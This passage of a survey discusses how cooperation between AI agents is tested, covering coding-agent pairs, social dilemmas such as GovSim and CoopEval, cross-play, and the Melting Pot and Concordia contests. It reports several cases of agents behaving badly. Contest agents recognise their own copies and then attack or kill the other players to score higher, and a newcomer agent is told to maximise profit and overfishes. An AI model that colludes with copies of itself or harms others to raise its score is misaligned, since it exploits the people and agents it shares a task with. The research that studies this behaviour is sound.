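The second group arises partly because the agents work on separate copies of the code. An agent that cannot see its partner's code has to trust the partner when it says a task is done. If the partner pasted the changed lines into its message, the agent could check the claim.

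Concrete messages also seem to help in other kinds of work. *MECoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents in simulated physical environments, found that requests for a specific action, such as picking up an object, were associated with the largest gains. Dividing the work by room or subtask was associated with only slightly better results when agents could work in parallel, and with worse results when the steps had to follow one another. These correlations come from keyword searches and do not prove that the messages caused the gains.

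### Newer models and faulty tasks

The gap between one agent and two may depend heavily on how the two work together. In a later project report, CooperBench (2026), one GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the tasks, and two equal partners solved 51%. The partners could now fetch each other's code as well as send messages, and the system handled conflicts differently, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the newer model communicates better.

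Seeing each other's code also caused a new problem, because in 32% of the pairs both agents ended up with identical changes. The report describes how such pairs settled on one feature and lost the other. Teams did better when a lead agent combined both parts before submitting them, solving 61% to 62% of tasks, more than the single agent. In a smaller sample, removing the team's shared notes reduced solved tasks from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. The record of the work therefore seems to matter more than the opportunity to talk, at least in this harness.

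Some failures came from faulty tasks rather than from the agents. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmark's 652 tasks and rejected 183 as faulty. In one, the instructions call a setting "compress", but the tests look for "compression". In another, the tests require the exact words "Editing failed", which the instructions never mention. Because the benchmark combines features in pairs, just 38 faults accounted for all 183 rejected tasks.

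On the remaining 469 tasks, the order stayed the same. GPT-5.5 scored 66.3% alone, 59.1% as two equal partners and 74.4% as a team with a lead. Du and colleagues stand to gain from the audit because their own competing system overtook the team with a lead only after they excluded faulty tasks. But the comparison between one GPT-5.5 agent and two does not involve their system.

They also report that, on 47 of the valid tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 alone and 13 when working as two equal partners. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a newer model does not automatically close the gap between solo and paired performance.

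### Facts that nobody knows are missing

In the door test, both agents know they lack two digits. In Yadav and colleagues' study, a directory lists who has each piece of information. Pooling information is harder when no agent realises that anything is missing. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer.

Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers. All three know two advantages of supplier X. Supplier Y has three equally important advantages, but each agent knows a different one.

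| | Advantages of X | Advantages of Y | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent knows alone | 2 | 1 | X |
| What the team knows together | 2 | 3 | Y |

If the agents begin by stating their preferences, they will all say X and may end the discussion there. The team then fails even though no agent has refused a request or lied. To choose Y, at least some of them have to mention a fact that seems to count against their own preference, or ask what the others know.

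Such a test needs two controls. A single agent with all the facts should choose Y, which rules out a failure of reasoning. A single agent with only one member's facts should choose X, which rules out a bias towards Y. The tester can also swap the names of the suppliers. If a team then chooses wrongly, the log shows whether the agents never mentioned the decisive facts (a lack of positive signalling) or mentioned them but gave them too little weight (a lack of positive listening).

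Wu and colleagues used a similar design in tests where a teammate held a decisive fact without realising its importance. Gemini 4 Argon passed nearly all of these tests, so at least one leading model of 2026 can reliably find such facts when it is the only agent under test. A team of three copies of the model may still fail, because they might all start with the same preference and not think to ask.

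### Agreeing on what words refer to

A reference game tests whether agents that already share a language can also agree on how to describe something unfamiliar. A speaker and a listener see the same pictures, and the speaker must describe one so that the listener can pick it out. With four pictures, a listener who guesses at random will be right 25% of the time.

Lowe and colleagues consider the success rate an adequate measure of communication in such games, because the agents only send and interpret messages. But the success rate does not separate the speaker's skill from the listener's. To separate them, the tester has to pair each speaker with several listeners, or give different listeners the same recorded descriptions.

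In a repeated reference game, the same pair of players sees the same pictures over many rounds. People usually shorten their descriptions as they go, for example from "the one that looks like a person kneeling with raised arms" to "the kneeler". The tester records the success rate and the number of words. If descriptions get shorter while the listener keeps choosing correctly, the pair has probably formed a convention.

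Replacing the listener shows whether the short name depends on the pair's shared history. A good speaker will return to a longer description for the new partner, while one that keeps saying "the kneeler" is not adjusting for a partner that did not see the earlier rounds. The tester can also make the two agents swap roles. If an agent uses a name as a speaker but does not understand it as a listener, *Emergent Language* calls the pair's language asymmetric, meaning that a word's meaning depends on who uses it. With language models, the harness has to keep the earlier rounds in the prompt so that the agents can build on them.

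Codenames tests a related skill with ordinary words. A player gives a single clue that should lead a teammate to several words on the table but not to the others, so the player has to predict which associations the teammate will make. Suppose the team's words are "king" and "castle", and "knight" belongs to the opponents. The clue "chess" fits all three words, so "palace" is safer.

Codenames results can be hard to interpret. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, more than a third of the games in the final stage contained a rule error, so a win may be weak evidence that the clues were good. Copies of one model may also understand each other's clues because they make the same associations, as the word-embedding players did in Decrypto. A tester can check this by giving the same clues to a different model. If that model's guesses are much worse, the clues depended on associations that only the copies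 shared.

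## Tests in which the agents' interests conflict

In Yadav and colleagues' study, an agent lost nothing by sharing information. When interests conflict, helping a partner may leave an agent worse off, so a low cooperation score is harder to interpret.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that shows why. In its version of the Trust Game, player 1 has already put $1 into player 2's business and must decide whether to invest another $4. The business multiplies every investment by four. Without knowing player 1's choice, player 2 must decide whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them all. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

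| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 invests | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Player 1 holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 earns more by keeping the money, whatever player 1 does. If player 1 works this out, it should hold back, because 4 is better than 0. Both then get 4, although they could have had 10 each. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will share with probability q, it can expect 10q from investing and 6q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 2q from holding back, so investing is better only if q is above one half. A player that holds back may therefore have understood its partner better than one that invests.

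The agent may also have been unable to work out the payoffs, or have understood them but been unwilling to let player 2 gain. To separate these from a rational refusal to be exploited, a tester can first ask the agent what each pair of choices yields, and then tell it that player 2 is a script that always shares. Against this script, investing yields 10 instead of 6, so an agent that held back only to avoid exploitation should now invest. An agent that answers the payoff questions correctly and still holds back is probably unwilling.

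How to judge player 2's choice also depends on the agent's instructions. Keeping everything is a failure if player 2's user asked for a fair deal, but it is what the user wanted if they asked for as much money as possible.

### Stories with a required payoff structure

Real conflicts seldom come with a payoff table, so Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tried to collect many short stories that each have the structure of a particular game. The structure has to be right because defection is rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but not necessarily in one repeated indefinitely.

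They used four games. In the dictator game, one party decides how to split something and the other has to accept. In their version of the ultimatum game, the second party can reject its share, but the first keeps its own either way. The punishment game offers a harsh, a proportionate and a lenient penalty for someone who has broken an agreement. The fourth game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Numerical payoffs proved hard to turn into stories, so writers instead had to explain in words why their story had three properties:

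1. Both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. Whatever the other party does, each party prefers to defect.
3. When a party gains by defecting, the other party loses.

In one story, the east and west coasts of the United States are at war. A coast that attacks a passive opponent wins, but if both attack, the states in between unite against them. The third property follows from the first two, so asking for it mainly checks whether the writer understands the game.

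Crowdworkers wrote some of the stories, and the researchers checked and edited these by hand. They rejected 34 of 80 Prisoner's Dilemmas, often because the story described a different game, but only 5 of 99 punishment stories. An early language model, text-davinci-002, wrote 1,200 more. Three contractors answered yes/no questions about each one, and a story failed if a majority found a fault. This removed 66% of the model's Prisoner's Dilemmas, many of which had an incoherent explanation of why a party would want to defect.

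The checking was unreliable as well. When the researchers answered the same questions for 20 stories per game, they disagreed with the contractors' majority on at least one question in 85% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with about 30% for the other games. Chan and colleagues call this the false positive rate, although one disagreement does not always mean that a story describes the wrong game. The model wrote 136 of the 182 Prisoner's Dilemmas in the final dataset of 786 stories, so most of them come from the least reliable part of the data.

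Larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions chose the cooperative option more often. But their choices did not differ significantly between prompts that described a single encounter and prompts that described an endlessly repeated one, which suggests that the models were not responding to the incentives. The largest model cooperated much less when the prompt told it to act as a game theorist, so it could apparently reason its way to defection but did not do so by default. In these tests the models only picked from a list of options. The researchers also held 36 open-ended dialogues in which text-davinci-003 advised one of the parties. Its first advice was cooperative in 29 of them, and in 15 it suggested an option that the story had not offered, such as negotiating. These models are long outdated, and their answers had no consequences for anyone in either format.

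### GovSim: sharing a stock of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents' choices affect later months. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then announces all the catches, and the agents can talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

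The most that the group can catch without shrinking the stock is

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the stock in month t and g is the growth factor, here 2. With a full lake this is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third catch empties the lake. Restraint pays even for selfish agents, since 10 tons a month adds up to 120 tons each over the year, whereas emptying the lake in the first month gives each agent only 20. However, an agent that expects the others to empty the lake has little reason to hold back.

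Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics. Across all three, GPT-4o kept the resource from running out for the full year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the 15 models never did, and the small ones usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues then removed the conversations for the four best models, and over-use rose by 22%. Promises matter more in GovSim than in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other agents see each agent's catch and can respond the next month. The agents used most conversations to agree on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Some of the benefit of conversation may therefore come from working out a sustainable limit together, which would help even if no agent were tempted to cheat.

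In the prompt experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. They based it on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" The addition lengthened survival by four months on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. They may have improved because they had this number, not because of the moral principle. A fairer comparison would give one group the number alone and another the moral question alone.

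Other evidence also points to inability. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch alone, without a group, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because stronger models tend to be better at most things, but fear of its neighbours cannot explain why an agent overfishes when it is alone.

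Conflict matters more in a variant where a fifth agent joins after three months. The newcomer has seen none of the earlier months and is instructed to maximise its own profit. With GPT-4o, survival fell from 53% of runs to 33%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that large models could sustain the lake with or without the added sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. Curvo and colleagues also tested newer models, of which DeepSeek-V3 was among the best and GPT-4o-mini did badly in the ordinary version. When these two fished in the same lake, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it. They used only the fishing scenario from the original three, but added one in which housemates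 must clear away trash before it makes the house unlivable. They did three runs per set-up for the original models and five for the new experiments. Researchers still build on the simulation, for instance in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but the models in the original study and the replication are now old.

### CoopEval: changing the rules instead of the agents

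A platform where agents from different companies meet cannot control what each agent wants, but it can change the rules under which they meet. Tewolde and colleagues, who presented CoopEval at the ICML 2026 conference, compared several such rules, which they call cooperation mechanisms, in the Trust Game and three other dilemmas:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
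- Public Goods Game: three players can each keep one point or contribute it. The pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it gave.
- Traveler's Dilemma: two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each player therefore gains by going just below the other, until both name 2.

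The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each one to maximise its own points and did not name the game. The researchers tested every combination of models three times, except under the reputation rules, where the partners kept changing. That came to more than 50,000 decisions under these mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.
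- Reputation: players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. A second version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator's plan is public, for example "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect".
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

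For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a plan and the group votes on which one to use.

Each mechanism can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Suppose that two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until one defects, and then defect for ever. Cooperating earns 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 2 + … = 10 points on average. Defecting at once earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. A contract can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. If a defector must give the other player 2 points, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

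Tewolde and colleagues prove that under all four mechanisms, cooperation can be an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The agents therefore still face a coordination problem, because each must expect the others to choose the better outcome.

To compare games, the researchers rescale the payoffs:

Score = (u − u_D) / (u_C − u_D)

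Here u is the average payoff, u_D is the payoff when everyone defects and u_C is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average scores below come from the paper, and the scores for the separate games are calculated from the payoffs it reports.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
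| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, earlier partners too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

With no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, which was the competent choice because the prompt asked for as many points as possible. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, but partly out of confusion. It sometimes recognised that one action was always better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It had the lowest score, −0.13, because the other models exploited it. A high rate of cooperation can therefore indicate that a model is playing badly.

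One agent can also do badly even when the group average is high. Under contracts in the Public Goods Game, the average payoff was 1.44, close to the highest possible average of 1.5. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, but Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Claude's figure has a large margin of error, but it fits the researchers' remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

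The researchers also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The average score rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1.00 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. This suggests that cooperating under these rules does not put a model at a disadvantage. However, the simulation only changes the mix of the same six models, so it does not show that the rules would withstand an agent built to exploit them.

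### When the co-players change

The score fell from 0.587 under repetition to 0.321 or less when agents met new partners and had to rely on the partners' records. The proportional drop was largest in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperation almost disappeared. Agents defected against defectors 80% to 100% of the time, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Agents therefore had little reason to build a good reputation.

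Agents scored lower when they also saw the records of earlier partners, although this information can help to distinguish a player that defects out of greed from one that is punishing a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler kind of record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The agents seem more likely to have had difficulty using the records than to have rationally refused to cooperate.

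The result applies to one way of presenting a reputation. Tewolde later suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents may have struggled because they had no way to agree on what a record meant. A simple public rating, such as "good" or "bad", might work better. CoopEval also gives agents only payoffs, while the Concordia contest put language models into social dilemmas written as stories.

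### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

Agents built on the same model may have another reason to cooperate. If two players are certain to make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because an agent's choice is evidence of what the other player will do, but causal decision theorists reject it because the choice does not cause the other player to do anything.

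The argument can also work for players that are similar but not identical. If the other player makes the same choice with probability x and otherwise defects, then with CoopEval's payoffs cooperating gives an expected payoff of 2x and defecting gives 1, so cooperation is better when x is above one half. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − x, defecting gives x + 3(1 − x), and cooperation is better only when x is above three quarters.

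In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, using a score from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached about 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The effect was much weaker in games with more than two players, and for some models it depended on whether the prompt described similarities or differences.

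In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the welfare of both players. This suggests that they cooperated because they expected to gain from it, but they rarely had good grounds for that expectation. They responded in much the same way whichever set of questions the similarity score came from, and Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged their similarity to another agent from its reasoning, they tended to overestimate it.

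An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless similarity score is easy to exploit, since an opponent only has to claim to be similar. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity signals among the three most effective mechanisms tested so far, but a test of competence should also check whether agents ignore scores that predict nothing. One way is to give them a record of earlier games in which partners with high scores defected.

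### Are stronger reasoners less cooperative?

Some researchers conclude from social dilemmas that better reasoning makes language models less cooperative. Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 in support. Li and Shirado found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games. The second finding is more worrying because cooperation can benefit a player when a game is repeated, so free-riding is not necessarily the competent choice. o3's withholding in Yadav and colleagues' study is also consistent with the view that better reasoning reduces cooperation, although they found almost no correlation between general capability and results.

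CoopEval supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. In single games, the newer models defected more than GPT-4o both with and without reasoning. The cleanest comparison is Gemini 3 Flash, which played both ways and almost always defected in each. GovSim points in the opposite direction, because the most capable models of 2024 were the most likely to preserve the resource.

The rival conclusion is that stronger models respond better to incentives, defecting or cooperating depending on which gives them the higher payoff under the rules. The large gains from contracts and mediation support this, as do the models' explanations, in which they most often cite their own payoff. Under mediation, the four agents based on Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was in its interest. The main evidence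 against this conclusion comes from the reputation results, where Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker models elsewhere, did best and both versions of Gemini were among the worst.

Both conclusions may be partly right, because an agent that closely follows its own payoff will look selfish in a single dilemma and cooperative under a good contract. On current evidence, the second conclusion explains more of CoopEval's results, at least where the rules state the incentives plainly. But CoopEval told every agent to maximise its own points, so it cannot show how willing the models are to cooperate when they aren't told to be selfish. Repeating the single games with an instruction to maximise the players' combined points would help test this. A capable model that had defected only because of its instructions should then cooperate. If a model understood the payoffs and still defected, that would be much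 better evidence that it is unwilling to cooperate.

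## Choosing the partners an agent is tested with

In CoopEval, agents cooperated less when they met new partners every round. Most of the other experiments described so far avoid this difficulty by pairing a model with copies of itself. An agent can get a perfect score on that kind of test even if it fails with all other partners.

Suppose two players each choose A or B and earn 1 point if their choices match. One company's agent always picks A, and another company's always picks B.

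| | Partner always picks A | Partner always picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always picks A | 1.0 | 0 |
| Agent always picks B | 0 | 1.0 |

Each of the two agents scores 1.0 with its own copy (self-play) and 0 with the other agent (cross-play). A third agent that tosses a coin would average 0.5 with its own copy and with each of the other two. Self-play would therefore rank it last, but cross-play would rank it first, because the other two would average only 0.25 across their two partners.

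### Cross-play and Other-Play

With n agents, a tester can run every pair and average the results for all pairs of different agents:

Cross-play score = Σ J(πᵢ, πⱼ) / n(n − 1), for all i ≠ j

Here πᵢ is agent i's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and J is the average score of a pair.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did this with neural networks trained to play two-player Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. They compared four training methods and trained 12 agents with each: three runs for each of four network designs.

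| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard, with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores hardly differ between the methods, but cross-play scores range from near zero to near the maximum. The agents in the first row learned the same game by the same method, but each developed its own code for hints. One used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

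Hu and colleagues call the underlying problem zero-shot coordination. The players know the rules but cannot practise together, and their developers prepare them separately, with no chance to agree on a strategy.

Their solution, Other-Play, changes what an agent practises. Ordinary self-play looks for two policies with the highest joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

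where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi, this means that the two players see the colours swapped in different ways during training. A convention that gives one particular colour a secret meaning then stops working, so the agents don't learn it.

A simpler game shows the effect. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and earn 1.0 with their copies. But those nine levers are interchangeable, so a stranger matches the choice only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both players can identify it however the levers are labelled. Agents trained with Other-Play therefore choose that lever and earn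 0.9.

Other-Play can still leave two agents with incompatible strategies. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 every time and another gives 1.8 half of the time. Both are unique and have the same average reward, so two separately trained agents may settle on different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that Other-Play is not optimal for this reason. Adding a fixed rule for breaking ties makes it optimal, but Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues object that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid such arbitrary rules.

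Both papers assume that labels have no shared meaning, but people and language models do share meanings, so a red tile or a familiar city can serve as a focal point. A tester can still use relabelling to check language models, for example by showing two players the same options in different orders.

### Human partners

Hu and colleagues use cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people. To check whether it is a good substitute, they recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, knowing nothing about either. The order of the agents alternated, and each shuffled deck was used twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

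| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. This is good evidence that it was the better partner, but nearly half of its games ended early, so it was still not a very good one. Teams that lost their last life kept the points they had already earned, which raises both averages.

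The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. It scored less than half of that with people. Cross-play is therefore a useful test only if the partners differ from the agent in the ways its eventual partners will.

Language models may also match each other's answers but not people's, as happened in the coordination games of Aharon and colleagues (2026). That study used answers that people had given earlier, so the models and the people could not react to each other.

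### Adapting during play

An agent that knows nothing about its partner in advance may still learn from what the partner does. Researchers call this ad hoc teamwork, and an early example was a robot that joins an existing football team. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken (2005) and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues (2010). The partners may never have prepared for strangers, and the new agent has to work out how they behave. This differs from zero-shot coordination, where all players have prepared for meeting strangers and none has time to learn.

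How well an agent seems to adapt depends on its partners. Suppose the game with options A and B lasts ten rounds. A "copier" starts with A or B and then repeats its partner's previous choice. The table shows in how many rounds each pair of players choose the same option.

| Focal agent | Always A | Always B | Copier, starts with A | Copier, starts with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 7.25 |
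| Copier, starts with A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.25 |

The copier adjusts to a stubborn partner after one round. But when it meets a copier that starts with B, both switch every round and never match. If the tester uses only stubborn partners, the copier averages 9.5 and the agent that always picks A averages 5. These averages are reversed if the tester uses only copiers as partners.

*JaxAHT* (2026) compares training methods for ad hoc teamwork on Hanabi, Overcooked and a food-gathering game, with the same amount of computing power for each method. No method was consistently best. Explicitly modelling the partner helped mainly when players had different roles.

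In most research on ad hoc teamwork, players could not send messages or had only a small, fixed set of signals. *The Collaboration Gap* extends ad hoc teamwork to language models that can write freely to a partner they have never met. An agent can ask about its partner's intentions, so the tester has to separate what the agent learned by asking from what it inferred by watching.

### Melting Pot: residents and visitors

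Melting Pot is a collection of games for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It keeps the environment (the "substrate") separate from the co-players (the "background population"). In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) test agents in different proportions. To explain why, they give the example of a company that builds self-driving cars and does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority.

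In Melting Pot, agents can train in the test environment for as long as their developers like, but they never meet their co-players before the test. Because they have already trained in the environment, a poor result is unlikely to come from unfamiliar rules. Each environment can be used for many tests, since a new set of co-players makes a new scenario. The first version had 21 environments and more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has over 50 environments and over 250 scenarios, and adds full support for players with different roles, such as a Bach fan and a Stravinsky fan who want to go to the same concert.

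In resident mode, focal agents are in the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. GovSim's variant with a greedy newcomer resembles this mode. In visitor mode, focal agents are in the minority and must notice how the others behave and adapt to them. The examples below come from scenarios listed in *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*.

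| Environment | Resident mode | Visitor mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: apples grow only if someone cleans the river, which earns nothing | Players that never clean join the group | The agent joins players that take turns, starting with cleaning |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Players that always defect join the group | The agent joins players that cooperate until someone has defected on them twice |
| Allelopathic Harvest: berries grow faster if everyone plants one colour, but players prefer different colours | Players that plant only red or only green berries join the group | The agent joins players that all plant green |

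An agent can pass one kind of test and fail the other. An agent that always cooperates fits in well with a cooperative majority, but a group of such agents has no defence against a defector. An agent that copies the majority may be a good visitor but do nothing to build cooperation among residents.

A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of one focal agent. In an environment about chemical reactions, a group of agents did well with their training partners but badly in this mode, because some of them had specialised in one job and relied on others to do the rest. Universalisation is a form of self-play, but here it revealed a weakness that the group's training score did not show.

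In every mode, the main score is the average reward of the focal agents:

R̄ = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], for the m focal players

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, each in an ordinary version and a "prosocial" version that rewarded agents for the whole group's result. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two methods did about as well as the ordinary ones in training but were closer to random play in the test scenarios. The prosocial agents had practised only with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. A good agent apparently has to cooperate with some partners and protect itself from others.

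### How fixed rules won a contest for learning agents

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in four of these environments. Teams could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier results.

The winning entry followed hand-written rules instead of learning, and some of these rules helped its agents recognise each other. In a game about claiming territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that did not make the same moves as a stranger. The agents then tried to attack any strangers they could reach. Trivedi and colleagues also describe a game in which two focal agents killed the only background player and divided the territory between them.

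These agents adapted to unfamiliar partners, but in a way that defeats the purpose of a test of cooperation. They could do well this way because the score counted only the focal agents' rewards. High-scoring teams often left the background players with low rewards, especially when their entries used hand-written rules. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed also measuring the background players' average reward, and Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several measures of welfare would have discouraged such behaviour. A tester can also include background players that imitate the focal agents' opening moves, which makes it harder for agents to recognise their copies.

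### The Concordia contest

The organisers then applied the same design to language models in a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the contest, which attracted 197 participants. Final agents were submitted by 25 teams.

Concordia is software for simulations in ordinary language. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. For instance, a fruit seller may admit that her apples are bruised, suggest that they would make a good pie, and lower her price from one and a half coins to one and a quarter. A language model called the game master then decides what happens and describes it to the agents. Another model-based component turns the outcome into a score.

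All agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times per step. Teams wrote only the harness, so richer teams could not win by using a better model, and differences between entries come from the harness or from chance.

The contest had five environments. Before it began, the organisers tagged each one with the abilities they thought it required.

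| Environment | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to meet at the same pub, which may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
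| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking and earning wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must satisfy their own people | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams first developed their agents on public scenarios with co-players that were inclined to cooperate. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, again in resident and visitor modes. These scenarios differed from the public ones in the time and place of their stories, the number of players and the co-players. Some included co-players that were not inclined to cooperate, to test whether agents could protect themselves.

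Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline that the organisers call the "rational agent", and most of the others did about as well as the baseline or worse. Elaborate harnesses therefore added little in most cases, at least with this model.

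Smith and colleagues estimate that five tags each reduced the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. In their profiles of the agents' abilities, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

These estimates are weak evidence about separate abilities, because there are more tags than environments. Persuasion applies to every environment except Haggling, so its effect is hard to distinguish from Haggling being easier. Coordination appears only in Pub Coordination, always together with hidden information and social networks. To measure how much harder persuasion makes a task, a tester would need two versions of the same story, one where the other villagers already support the alliance and one where the agent has to win them over.

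### What changed when the best agents met

The five best agents and the baseline then played a final round with each other. The table gives their Elo ranks, which depend on how agents do relative to one another.

| Agent | Main idea | Rank on held-out scenarios, out of 26 | Rank in the final, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | Choose one of several "expert" personalities to suit the situation | 1 | 6 |
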